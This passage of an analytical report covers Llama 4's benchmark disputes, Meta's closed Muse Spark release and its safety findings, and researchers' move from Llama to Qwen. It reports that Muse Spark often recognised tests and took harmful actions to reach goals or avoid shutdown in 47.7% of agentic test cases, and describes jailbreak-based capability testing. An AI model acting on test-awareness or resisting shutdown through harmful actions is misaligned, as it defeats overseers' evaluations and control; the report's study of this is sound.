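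The gap was much wider on long texts. Meta advertised that Scout could take in 10 million tokens, but it had trained the model on texts of no more than 256,000 tokens and relied on the model's design to handle longer ones. Meta's evidence was that Scout could find a planted passage in a long text and predict code well across 10 million tokens. A harder test from the fiction website Fiction.live required models to follow changes in a story and track what each character knew. With 120,000 tokens of text, Scout scored 15.6% and Maverick 28.1%, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6%. Maverick did no better on this test than Llama 3.3 70B.

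Maverick also did poorly on at least one outside coding test. VentureBeat reported a user's finding that it solved 16% of the 225 tasks in the aider polyglot benchmark, well below DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

These results suggest that Llama 4 was a competent general model with serious weaknesses, but its reputation was worse. A year later, Fortune (2026) wrote that critics had widely panned it as "a dud". The dispute over a public ranking probably explains much of the difference.

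### The experimental version of Maverick

LMArena, a ranking website now called Arena, shows visitors two anonymous answers to the same prompt and asks them to vote for the better one. It converts the votes into scores on a scale where

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) ÷ 400)).

Voters prefer the higher-scoring model about 64% of the time when it leads by 100 points and 57% of the time when it leads by 50.

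Meta announced a score of 1417 for Maverick, and The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reported that this put the model in second place. Meta attributed the score to an "experimental chat version" that it did not release. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, called this "sneaky" and a slight to the people who build on Meta's models. He also thought the downloadable version was quite smart and had a more reasonable tone than the ranked one.

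Arena published more than 2,000 of the votes along with the prompts and answers. The experimental model wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emojis. When Arena adjusted its scores for length and formatting, the model dropped from second place to fifth. In a statement reproduced in Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. Arena also promised to update its policies. The existing rules had not specifically forbidden customised versions, according to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*.

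Arena then added the public version of Maverick, which ranked 32nd on 12 April. The Decoder warned against giving the rank too much weight, since the differences between models were often marginal and the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The low rank is therefore weak evidence about Maverick's general ability, but better evidence that users could learn little from the advertised score about the model they could download.

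The version of Maverick tuned to win votes would have been useful for research on flattery, because safety researchers could have compared its internals with those of the ordinary Maverick. Without its weights, they had only the answers that Arena published.

### Private testing and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

At the end of April, Singh, Nan and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Arena's problems went beyond one model. They analysed records of two million votes on 243 models from 42 developers. They also collected 5,800 comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 to find models that developers were testing privately. They identified 27 from Meta, all in March, and 10 from Google. Another 16 in Arena's separate ranking for image tasks brought Meta's total to 43. They found none from academic labs.

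Private testing can distort a ranking if the developer publishes only the best result. A measured score depends partly on which users happen to vote, so some variants will score above their true level by luck. If a developer tests N variants and keeps the highest score, then

expected highest of N scores > expected score of any one variant,

even when all the variants are equally good.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site with models from Cohere, where eight of the 13 authors worked. Two identical copies of an 8B model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a 32B model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

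Arena replied that the scores of the identical copies were within the normal margin of error, about 20 points either way. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who can choose between two results can keep the one that scored higher by chance. Arena made a stronger argument about the size of the benefit, which Singh and colleagues had estimated by simulation. In the main text of their paper, the benefit is given as about 50 points from testing 20 variants, but in a summary box it is about 100 points from testing ten. Arena pointed out that such figures depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had chosen themselves. Its own estimate was 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes came in.

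The two sides were partly measuring different things. Arena's figure measures the gain from luck, which new votes remove. But a developer with many variants can also pick the one whose style voters like best, and that advantage lasts. Arena considers this a real improvement and says a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. The experimental Maverick is a problem for that view, because much of its appeal seems to have come from the length and formatting of its answers.

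Arena and its critics also disagreed about whether its testing policy was fair. Arena said that the policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many models as the site had room for. It had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, more than it had for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues disclosed that Cohere's models compete on Arena and that they began the study after noticing that one of these models rarely appeared in votes. Willison, who has no such stake, was disappointed that Arena's first response did not address developers' incentive to test dozens of models and publish only the best score.

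Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. This rule would have applied to Meta. How much Meta gained from its 27 tests is unknown, because Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores.

### Meta's denial and LeCun's account

An anonymous post on a Chinese-language forum, supposedly by a Meta researcher, alleged that managers had suggested mixing benchmark questions into the training data. VentureBeat could not verify the post, and many readers doubted it was genuine. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that Meta had trained on test sets, saying "that's simply not true and we would never do that."

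Al-Dahle blamed the uneven quality on early software faults. Meta had released the models as soon as they were ready, and he expected hosting companies to need several days to get them running properly. Such faults could explain why users of different services had different experiences, but not the Arena result, because Meta had submitted a different model from those it released.

In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that Llama 4's benchmark results "were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as saying that the team used different models for different benchmarks to get better scores. LeCun was leaving to start a company and was openly critical of Meta, but Fortune also reports that Meta admitted using unreleased versions tuned for particular tasks. Neither account supports the claim about training on test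 questions, because a developer can inflate its results by choosing a specially tuned model for each benchmark without training on the answers.

According to The Decoder's report of the interview, LeCun also said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. Meta then reorganised its AI work that summer.

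### Memory needs for Scout and Maverick

Llama 4's benchmark scores were little reason for a safety group that used Llama 3.1 8B or Llama 3.3 70B to reject it. A study of refusals or deception needs a model that shows the behaviour, and a weaker model is often good enough. AuditBench, for example, still used Llama 3.3 70B in 2026, when much stronger models existed. Llama 4 Maverick was about as capable as GPT-4o on average, and its trouble with long texts would matter mainly in studies that use long documents or conversations.

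A lab can't use a model that doesn't fit its hardware or tools, however good the model is. The memory needed for Llama 4's weights depends on total parameters, not active ones, because all the parameters must stay loaded.

| Model | 16-bit weights | 8-bit weights | 4-bit weights | 80 GB GPUs needed to hold the 16-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB | 2 |
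| Llama 4 Scout | 218 GB | 109 GB | 55 GB | 3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 800 GB | 400 GB | 200 GB | 10 |

ApX's *Llama 4 Scout* gives a memory requirement of 203 GB (in binary gigabytes) for Scout at 16 bits, plus 5 GB to run the model on a text of about 8,000 tokens.

Meta advertised that Scout fits on one H100 GPU and Maverick on one server with eight. Scout fits only at four bits per parameter. According to CanItRun, a practical four-bit file is 67 GB and needs about 72 GB to run. That leaves little of the GPU's 80 GB for recording the model's internal activity or for further training. Maverick also needs lower precision, because its 16-bit weights exceed the server's 640 GB of GPU memory.

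A group that ran Llama 3.1 8B on a single GPU would need more than 13 times as much memory for Scout, which does not fit on a 24 GB graphics card even at four bits. But a group that ran Llama 3.3 70B on two 80 GB GPUs could run Scout on the same machine at eight bits. Scout also does only about a quarter as much arithmetic per token as the 70B model, which is an advantage in studies that generate thousands of answers, such as automated audits.

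### No small dense successor

Earlier Llama releases included text models with 8B, 3B and 1B parameters. Scout is small only in the number of parameters it uses for each token, though Meta's launch post, which Willison quotes, called it the company's "highest performing small model". Capacity noted at the time that the smallest Llama 4 model was considerably larger than the small models in Llama 3.2. Meta did not later release a smaller general-purpose Llama 4 model. The 12B Llama Guard 4 is a classifier and cannot substitute for a chat model.

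Even a lab with enough memory would have had to rebuild its autoencoders, probes and LoRA adapters, as if it had switched to another company's model. A tool trained on a single expert's activity also needs about 128 times as much text to collect the same number of examples, because each of Maverick's 128 routed experts processes on average only one token in 128. Researchers can avoid this by reading the layer's combined output, as most probes do, but then they can't see what each expert contributed.

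Llama 4 suited researchers better than Llama 3.3 in one respect, because Meta released base versions of both Scout and Maverick. Google Cloud's *Llama 4 Scout 17B-16E* lists the base Scout among the variants that customers can run themselves. A group could compare either model before and after Meta's tuning, which was impossible with Llama 3.3. It would need enough hardware to run both versions, though not necessarily at the same time.

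### Licence limits in the European Union

Much of Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* carried over from earlier Llama licences, including the requirement that anyone who distributes a derivative start its name with "Llama". The important restriction for European researchers is in the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which withholds the licence to multimodal models from people domiciled in the European Union and from companies with their principal place of business there.

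Meta had used the same wording for Llama 3.2, but Europeans could still use that release's text-only models. Every Llama 4 model is multimodal, so the clause covers them all. Giving Scout only text does not avoid the restriction, because it applies to the model regardless of input.

There are two exceptions. People in the EU may use products that contain Llama 4, although a chat product would not give them access to the model's internals. Meta also says in its answers to developers that someone who lives in the EU but works for a company based elsewhere may use the models for that job. The policy does not mention universities, so it is unclear how it applies to those in the EU. But a doctoral student who lives in the EU and downloads Scout for an independent project has no licence to use it. The student could still use the text-only models Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B.

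## Meta Superintelligence Labs and the closed Muse Spark

A year after Llama 4, Meta had a new AI lab and a new flagship model whose weights it did not release. Its public position on open models had already been shifting. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg presented them as good for the world and for Meta, while reserving the right to hold back a dangerous one. By July 2026 Meta was selling access to a closed model. Meta's chief AI officer has said the weights were withheld because of biological risk, and the company's own tests largely support that explanation. But senior staff were reportedly discussing a closed model nine months before the release, so safety was probably not the only reason.

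### Zuckerberg's case for open models in 2024

In an essay published alongside Llama 3.1 in July 2024, Zuckerberg said Meta was committed to open-source AI, by which he meant open-weight models like Llama. Fortune (2025) quotes his claim that open source is "necessary for a positive AI future" because it would spread the benefits of AI widely and stop a few companies from holding all the power.

In the essay, Zuckerberg also explained why openness suited Meta. Unlike companies with closed models, Meta did not sell access to its models, so it lost no such revenue by giving Llama away. He also expected AI to stay so competitive that releasing any one model would not give rivals a large advantage. He did not present either point as a condition for staying open, but Meta would have less commercial reason to do so if it began to sell access or thought it had a lead worth protecting.

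In an April 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Zuckerberg said Meta would not release a model openly if its abilities were qualitatively different and releasing it seemed irresponsible. He set no specific threshold.

### The February 2025 framework

Meta turned this condition into a written policy the following February. Its Frontier AI Framework (Meta, 2025) sorted models by how much they would help someone carry out a catastrophic cyberattack or an attack with chemical or biological weapons. A "high" risk model would give significant help without making the attack possible by itself. Meta would restrict such a model to a core research team and not release it outside the company while trying to reduce the risk to "moderate". If a model would uniquely enable an attack and Meta could not reduce the risk, Meta would stop developing it.

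In the same document, Meta said it intended to "continue to openly release models to the ecosystem", in line with these rules. Open release therefore remained the default, with an exception for dangerous models. Outsiders could not easily predict when Meta would apply the exception, because senior managers made the final judgement and, as Meta acknowledged, evaluation science could not yet provide definitive numerical limits.

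### The new lab and the July 2025 letter

After Llama 4, Zuckerberg looked outside Meta for someone to lead its AI work. In June 2025 the company paid $14.3 billion for a 49% nonvoting stake in Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers. The deal brought in Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as Meta's first chief AI officer (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*). On 30 June Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs, led by Wang. The lab included FAIR, Meta's long-standing research division, and a new team that would build the next language models.

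Meta then recruited researchers from rival labs with pay packages that reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars. Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026) describes the choice of Wang, then 28, as a bet that an outsider's urgency would matter more than a veteran researcher's experience. Many of the people building Meta's next flagship model had therefore not worked on the Llama releases.

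By July, senior members of the new lab were reportedly discussing a closed model, although a Meta spokesperson said the policy had not changed. At the end of that month, Zuckerberg published a letter titled *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that the benefits of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, should be shared with the world as broadly as possible. But he expected superintelligence to raise new safety concerns, and said Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

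The letter was consistent with the February framework, which already allowed Meta to hold back a risky model, but Zuckerberg's emphasis had changed. He now described open release as a possible source of AI's dangers, after describing it a year earlier as a protection against them.

He gave investors another reason on an earnings call the same day. He said some models were becoming too large for most outsiders to use, and that Meta was weighing whether sharing them would mainly help competitors. He still expected Meta to keep releasing leading open models.

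### The closed release of Muse Spark

Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called the closed release a pivot from the company's open-source strategy and reported a 6% jump in Meta's shares. Anyone could chat with the model through the Meta AI app and website, but Meta offered API access only to selected partners. Kahn notes that this made Muse Spark even more restricted than the paid models of Meta's rivals. A university lab could pay to run thousands of automated prompts on GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, but could do the same on Muse Spark only if Meta selected the lab as a partner.

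Meta said it hoped to open-source future versions. It named no model and no date.

Muse Spark was competitive but not the best. It scored 89.5% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, compared with 92.8% for GPT-5.4 and 94.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Meta acknowledged that the model was weaker at coding and long autonomous tasks. It also described Muse Spark as "small and fast by design" and said its new methods could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computation. Meta's description suggests that the model might have suited some labs that could not run Maverick, but they had no way to try it.

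Muse Spark would also have been an unusually good subject for safety research. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* says that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found the highest rate of evaluation awareness (a model recognising that it is being tested) it had observed. In Meta's own tests, Muse Spark said it suspected a test in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks and 2.0% of samples from internal ones. Meta found evidence that the awareness affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities.

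Another test gives an AI agent a chance to take harmful actions to achieve a goal or avoid being shut down. Muse Spark took such actions in 47.7% of cases, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. With the weights, researchers could have trained a probe to detect Muse Spark's internal representation of being tested, then suppressed that representation to see whether the model behaved worse. They could try the same experiment on Llama 3.3 70B, but it would not explain Muse Spark's behaviour.

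### Muse Spark's risk before mitigations

Wang gave his first interview about the model to the podcast *Core Memory*, which published it on 13 May as *Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck* (2026). In June he told Bloomberg Tech that Muse Spark had "triggered some high risk areas in the course of early training", particularly biological risk. TelecomLive's *Meta's highest paid employee Alexandr Wang 'admits' the company's previous AI policy* quotes the interview and reports that Wang believed other labs were running into the same problem.

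The safety report is stronger evidence than the interview. It is dated 28 April, 20 days after the launch, so Meta had documented the biological risk before Wang spoke to Bloomberg. Meta judged that without mitigations the model reached its "high" risk class for chemical and biological weapons. Wang also said that a number of other risks were elevated. The report supports this claim less well, because Meta rated both cybersecurity and loss of control "moderate or lower". However, those ratings apply to the finished model, and Wang was talking about early training.

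Part of the evidence comes from tests of laboratory knowledge. Muse Spark scored 49.7% on a test of practical virology problems, well above human experts. Llama 4 Maverick scored 26.1%, and Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 41.6%. High scores on such tests are hard to interpret because the knowledge they measure also helps people develop vaccines. Meta therefore worked with the AI company Faculty on 44 tasks that represent obstacles a real attacker would face.

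For these tasks, Meta tested a version of Muse Spark without the usual safety training and used a jailbreak to overcome its remaining refusals. Experts wrote a marking scheme for each task, and Meta called a model's answers "possibly enabling" if they earned at least half the points on average. Meta also tested leading open-weight models, which it did not name.

| Type of obstacle | Tasks | Muse Spark | Open-weight model A | Open-weight model B |
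|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making and preparing chemical agents | 15 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Obtaining, producing and releasing biological agents | 16 | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| Planning and carrying out an attack | 13 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| Total at or above "possibly enabling" | 44 | 30 | 29 | 12 |

(Meta's text gives Muse Spark's biological result as 53%, but its chart shows 8 of 16 tasks, or 50%.)

These results support Meta's "high" rating. A separate group of biosecurity and chemical security consultants reviewed some of the answers and agreed that the unprotected model could make an attack easier. But the results also weaken the case that publishing Muse Spark would have added much danger, because anyone could already download model A, which did almost as well.

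That comparison has limits. Model A also marked all the answers and may have favoured its own. The tests allowed no internet access or other tools, which might have helped Muse Spark more. Even an accurate tie would show only that the risk already existed, and a developer can reasonably refuse to add a second dangerous model.

### Mitigations and open weights

Meta brought the rating down to "moderate or lower" with several layers of protection. The Meta AI product refuses dangerous requests, and Meta looks for users who keep making them and monitors usage patterns over longer periods. On BioTIER, a set of 501 prompts about dangerous biology, Meta AI refused 98.0%, above the 80% minimum Meta set for release. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 95.4% and Kimi K2.5 refused 21.2%.

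The refusals also held up against five standard jailbreak methods. But these were fixed templates, and Meta had not yet tested the chemical and biological refusals against attackers who adapt to each answer. In a broader test of harmful requests, such attackers succeeded against Muse Spark 44.6% of the time. That figure is for the model without the extra protections in Meta AI.

Few of these mitigations would work after an open release, because Meta could not monitor downloaded copies and users could train the refusals away. The rating before mitigations is therefore a better guide to the risk of publishing the weights than the rating after them.

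Meta had revised its rules the day before the launch. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* lists the changes:

| Risk class | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Stop development | Develop with mitigations |
| High | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Moderate, or moderate or lower | Release | Deploy |

The revision tightened the framework in some respects. A model now counted as high risk if it could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic attack, and Meta added loss of control to the risks it assessed. But the new wording also made it clearer that Meta could use a high-risk model in its own products once it had added enough protection. The earlier framework had already told staff to reduce the risk to moderate, so Meta might have reached the same decision under the old rules.

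Meta says the new standards apply to open, API and closed releases, but the tests differ. Before publishing weights, Meta must consider attackers who retrain the model, and must itself train the model in dangerous subjects to estimate how capable it could become. Meta left malicious fine-tuning out of the Muse Spark report because it assumed users would not have the weights.

Meta therefore never published a test of whether an open Muse Spark would be safe. It published evidence that the model was dangerous without protections, and most of the protections it described depend on keeping the weights private. This is a good reason to withhold the model in that form. Meta might have been able to make a safer version by removing dangerous material from the training data, but the report does not assess that option.

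Meta also assumed there would be no API when it assessed the April release, and it postponed a full assessment of whether the model could help experts develop new biological weapons. Meta (2026) published another report on 3 June for Muse Spark Contemplating, a mode for harder problems, but that release was also within Meta AI. Meta's own rules required it to update its assessment soon if it gave users more ways to use the model, which it did in July by releasing the API.

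### Revenue as an explanation

On 9 July 2026 Meta opened an API for an updated model, Muse Spark 1.1, to developers in the United States. Quartz (2026) reports that this was the first time Meta had charged businesses for access to one of its AI models. Meta charged $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, which Zuckerberg said was roughly a quarter of what OpenAI and Anthropic charged for comparable models.

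This reversed one of the points in the 2024 essay. A company that sells access to its model has a direct reason to keep the weights closed. If Meta had released Muse Spark under a licence like Llama's, hosting companies could have offered the same model without paying to train it, and competition would have pushed the price towards the cost of running it. *Meta Sparks A Price War* describes Meta as having once presented itself as an open alternative to OpenAI and now presenting itself as a low-cost competitor.

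The timing also fits, because Meta offered selected partners a private preview of the API on the day Muse Spark came out, so it was probably considering paid access by then. It had committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing infrastructure, which gave it reason to look for new income. According to Meta's own account, *Build with Muse Spark, now available on Meta Model API* (de Paola, Treacy and Walters, 2026), developers began asking for access as soon as the model appeared in April.

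API revenue is a plausible but unproven motive for closing the model, and Meta did not publicly give it as the reason for withholding the weights. The service began as a public preview in one country, with $20 of free credit for new accounts, and Fortune (2026) quotes Zuckerberg's promise of "aggressive pricing", so Meta may have cared more about attracting developers than about immediate profit.

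### Reluctance to help competitors

Zuckerberg's remark on the July 2025 earnings call directly supports this explanation. Meta also had more to protect by April 2026. If its new methods cut the computation needed by more than a factor of ten, rivals would want to learn from them. Publishing the weights would have revealed the model's architecture, though not its training data or most of its training methods, and would have allowed unlimited distillation. API customers can also use a model's outputs for distillation, but the developer can watch for this and cut them off.

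Zuckerberg's remark does not fit Muse Spark perfectly. He was talking about models too large for most outsiders to run, whereas Meta described Muse Spark as small. The strongest closed developers would also have gained little from a model that trailed theirs on many tests. Weaker competitors would have benefited most, including the Chinese companies that were releasing their own open-weight models.

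Safety is the best-documented reason for withholding Muse Spark's weights in April 2026. It doesn't explain the July 2025 discussions well, because Meta was only beginning to rebuild its training methods then and could not have had test results for the finished model. Commercial motives and the general worry about future models that Zuckerberg expressed in his letter are both better explanations for those discussions, but the public record doesn't show how much each mattered.

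Zuckerberg's later comments make a purely safety-based explanation harder to accept. In September 2026 he argued that safety comes from checks and balances rather than restricted access, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is 'quite dangerous'*. He added that not everything Meta does is open source.

### What outside researchers could have known

A researcher who followed Meta's policies closely could have known by February 2025 that a future Llama might stay closed, although Meta had released every main Llama model up to then and said it intended to continue. Two months later, Llama 4 came out without a small model, so labs that needed a successor to the 8B Llama had a reason to look elsewhere, whatever Meta decided about openness.

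The clearest warning that Meta might stop opening its best models came in July 2025. Within a few weeks, the press reported discussions of a closed model, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would be careful about what it opened, and he told investors that sharing the largest models might mainly help competitors. All of this was public more than eight months before Muse Spark came out. After July 2025, it would have been unwise to plan a study that depended on Meta opening its next flagship.

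Still, nobody outside Meta could have been sure. The spokesperson had said the policy was unchanged, and Zuckerberg had told the same investors to expect more leading open models. Yann LeCun's departure in November 2025 was a weaker sign. He was a prominent advocate of open AI research, but he had other reasons to leave. The revised framework came out one day before the launch, too late to be a useful warning.

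It was sensible to avoid relying on a new Llama, but researchers did not have to give up the old ones, since none of Meta's statements threatened the licence for Llama 3.3 70B. AuditBench took roughly this approach by releasing both Llama and Qwen versions.

### A conditional commitment

Meta did not break an explicit promise when it closed Muse Spark. Zuckerberg had said in 2024 that Meta was committed to open-source AI, but he had also said it would withhold a model that seemed irresponsible to release. The 2025 framework made the commitment more precise by allowing Meta to publish models only if their risk was moderate. Muse Spark met that standard only with protections that Meta could not enforce on a downloaded copy, so on Meta's evidence it did not qualify for an open release.

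Outsiders have to take much of that evidence on trust. Meta helped design the attack tasks, kept them secret for good reasons, and chose the pass marks. Wang, who was responsible for the model's success, was also one of the two main decision-makers on its risk rating. The review by outside consultants helps, but they saw only some of the answers. With the weights, researchers could have checked how easy the safeguards were to remove, a question they had used Llama to study.

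The failed condition also applied to only one model, so it did not require Meta to stop publishing smaller or less dangerous models. Meta released one of these, Muse Glimmer, in August 2026.

People who relied on the 2024 essay have a stronger complaint about Meta's change of business model. Zuckerberg told developers that openness was sustainable for Meta because it did not sell access to its models. Two years later Meta was selling access, though he had never promised that it wouldn't.

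## The move from Llama to Qwen

Many researchers have moved from Llama to Qwen, the models made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Two large measurements from 2026 show that most of the move happened before Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026, and part of it before Llama 4. Many people also kept using the 2024 Llama models, though nobody seems to have counted how many of them do safety research. Alibaba has since withheld the weights of its flagship model, so researchers who switched may face the same problem again.

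### Model use in scientific papers

*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched the full text of 21 million scientific articles for the names of language models. "Llama" can also mean the animal, and an article may mention a model only to describe someone else's work. Dunivin therefore trained one classifier to check that an ambiguous name referred to a language model, and another to check that the article's authors had used the model. A third classifier removed statements disclosing that AI helped write or edit the article.

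The classifier that detected model use matched its reference labels 89% of the time. Another AI model produced those labels, after Dunivin checked it against 150 hand-coded passages. The classifier read each passage with the name of the model it discussed hidden, so its mistakes should not favour Qwen over Llama.

This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026. Dunivin separated papers that used one model family from those that used several. Researchers who use a single family have usually chosen it as their tool, while those who compare families tend to include whatever is standard at the time.

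| Model family | Share of single-family papers, January–June 2026 | Share of multi-family papers, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (closed models) | 44.2% | 64.6% |
| Qwen | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| Gemma | 1.9% | 14.6% |
| Mistral | 0.8% | 12.1% |
| GPT-OSS (OpenAI's open-weight models) | 0.7% | 6.4% |

Llama's share of single-family papers peaked at 12.0% in 2025 and then fell to 8.6%. Its share of multi-family papers peaked at 58.7% in 2024 and then fell to 41.3%. GPT's share of single-family papers fell much further, from 80.9% in 2023, so researchers were not giving up on open models in general.

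Llama's share was smaller, but many papers still used it. Dunivin's counts add up to 13,345 papers that used a Llama model in the first half of 2026, or about 30% of that period's total. Qwen appeared in 21,555, or 48%.

The figures for 2026 cover only six months, and papers often come out long after researchers chose a model. The figures also cannot show why researchers chose a model, and they count families rather than versions, so a paper on Llama 2 counts the same as one on Llama 4.

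The move to Qwen was much stronger in China than elsewhere. Among papers that used only one model family, Dunivin estimated that 37.1% of those from Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight model in 2026, after adjusting for date and research field. Among those with no visible link to China, the estimates were 9.2% for Chinese open-weight models and 18.5% for others, such as Llama and Gemma. The size of the gap between Chinese and other papers is uncertain because Dunivin could find the authors' country for only 39.5% of the 2026 papers that used Qwen.

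### Derivatives, downloads and tokens

Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, measured the use of open models more broadly, including by companies and hobbyists. They tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face and calculated, for each month,

derivative share = new derivatives of one developer's models ÷ new derivatives of all tracked models.

The count includes only derivatives downloaded more than five times, and excludes copies that only repackage a model to run on a personal computer. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and fell to 11% by February 2026. Qwen's rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026.

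Llama's share could fall without people making fewer Llama derivatives. If the total number of derivatives had quadrupled, a fall from 44% to 11% would leave the number of Llama derivatives unchanged. August 2024 is also a high starting point, since Meta had released Llama 3.1 the month before. In November 2023, Meta's share was 25%.

Lambert and Brand are inconsistent about when Qwen took the lead in derivatives. In one place they write that it led as early as June 2024, but elsewhere they attribute that month's unusual figure mostly to spam and put Meta ahead for the second half of 2024. They also write that Qwen's rise began with Qwen 2.5 in September 2024. The later date fits the rest of their data better, including Meta's August peak.

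Qwen passed Llama in total downloads in September 2025, when each had about 325 million. By March 2026 Qwen had 942 million and Llama had 476 million. Llama had thus gained about 150 million downloads in six months, even though Meta had released no new general-purpose Llama model since April 2025.

Llama's steepest fall was on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models through one API. Meta's share of the tokens that open models processed there dropped from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. But the data cover only the ten most used open models each month, so zero means that no Llama model made the top ten.

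Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) considered using OpenRouter's figures in *Economies of Open Intelligence* but decided against it, partly because OpenRouter's customers and choice of models are too limited. The figures are an especially poor guide to research on model internals, because they leave out researchers who run Llama on their university's own GPUs.

### No count for safety research

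Both measurements cover far more than safety research. There appears to be no published count of which model families safety researchers use, and the closest attempts each lack something essential.

*Whose Safety? (2026)* classified 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025 by topic and method. Interpretability was the largest topic, with 761 papers, and 37.6% of all the papers (about 820) analysed a model's internals. Most of those 820 must have needed a model's weights, but the paper didn't classify them by whose weights they used.

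*Frontier Lag* (2026) records model families in an audit of 18,574 papers that evaluate AI. Llama is one of the four families that account for 86.7% of the papers with a known main model. But the main model is defined as the most capable one in the paper, so a paper comparing GPT and Llama would usually count towards GPT. In addition, most of the papers are about medicine or span several disciplines.

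The CSET study by Miller and colleagues counted how many papers needed each open family's weights, which is closer to what safety research requires. It found 50 for Llama 3, 11 for the first Qwen and six for Qwen 1.5. But the cap of 100 papers per family distorts the comparison, and the latest papers are from 2024, before most of the move to Qwen.

Safety research has probably moved in the same direction as the wider figures, but not by the same amount. Safety researchers have reason to move more slowly because their labelled lies, autoencoders and model organisms were made for particular Llama models. Safety work would also have shifted less than average if Chinese institutions produced a smaller share of it. But AuditBench and several of the newest studies of deception already use Qwen.

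### Testing the causes against the dates

The main dates, mostly from Lambert and Brand, are as follows.

| Date | Event or measurement |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | Meta releases Llama 3.1 |
| August 2024 | Meta's share of new derivatives peaks at 44% |
| September 2024 | Alibaba releases Qwen 2.5 |
| December 2024 | The best Chinese open model passes the best American one on Arena |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1; Meta's OpenRouter share peaks at 37.4% |
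| April 2025 | Meta releases Llama 4; Alibaba releases Qwen 3 |
| May 2025 | Meta's share of new derivatives has settled at about 10% |
| August 2025 | No Llama model is in OpenRouter's monthly top ten |
| April 2026 | Meta releases Muse Spark without its weights |

The closure of Muse Spark came too late to explain these falls. The derivative figures end two months before it, and Dunivin's figures end less than three months after it, which left little time to choose a different model, run a study and publish the results. Even Zuckerberg's public warning in July 2025 that Meta would be careful about what it opened came after Meta's share of derivatives had settled near its new level. Any effect of the closure on model choice would appear only in later data, which would also reflect Meta's return to open releases between August and October 2026.

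Llama 4 is a more plausible cause of the decline, but it also came too late to have started it. Meta's derivative share had fallen from 44% to about 10% by May 2025, only a few weeks after Llama 4's release, so much of the fall probably came earlier. Llama's share of multi-family papers had also peaked in 2024.

Llama 4 better explains why the family never recovered. Neither Scout nor Maverick was among the ten most downloaded models of its size in May 2026. The drop in single-family papers between 2025 and 2026 also fits this explanation, since researchers choosing a tool in the second half of 2025 had no new small Llama to use. The OpenRouter figures are harder to interpret. Meta's share began to fall from its January peak around the time DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and by June DeepSeek's models handled up to 75.6% of the tokens.

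Competition is the most likely cause of the early decline. According to Williams (2025), Llama was the most prominent open-weight family until R1 came out, and R1's success led other Chinese companies to release open models. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* names quality as the main reason people adopted Chinese models, which had been the best open ones on most benchmarks for over a year. Lambert writes Interconnects, so it is not independent of *The ATOM Report*. He also campaigns for more investment in American open models, which gives him a reason to emphasise China's lead. But Dunivin, using different data, similarly concludes that scientists adopt open models only when those models are competitive on performance and cost.

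Qwen also came in more sizes, which could attract researchers who were content with an older model and would not switch for quality alone. Meta offered no text-only Llama 3 model between 8B and 70B, whereas Qwen 2.5 came in 14B and 32B as well as several smaller sizes. For a lab whose GPU could run a model larger than 8B but not a 70B one, Qwen would have been a better fit.

Licences may have contributed slightly to the move. Willison quotes Lambert's view that Llama and Gemma have very restrictive licences compared with their Chinese counterparts, so company IT departments are more likely to reject them. But Meta had just loosened its licence when Llama's share of derivatives peaked, and the terms changed little for most users afterwards. The licence therefore doesn't explain the fall, unless its restrictions only began to matter once good alternatives existed.

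### The persistence of old Llama models

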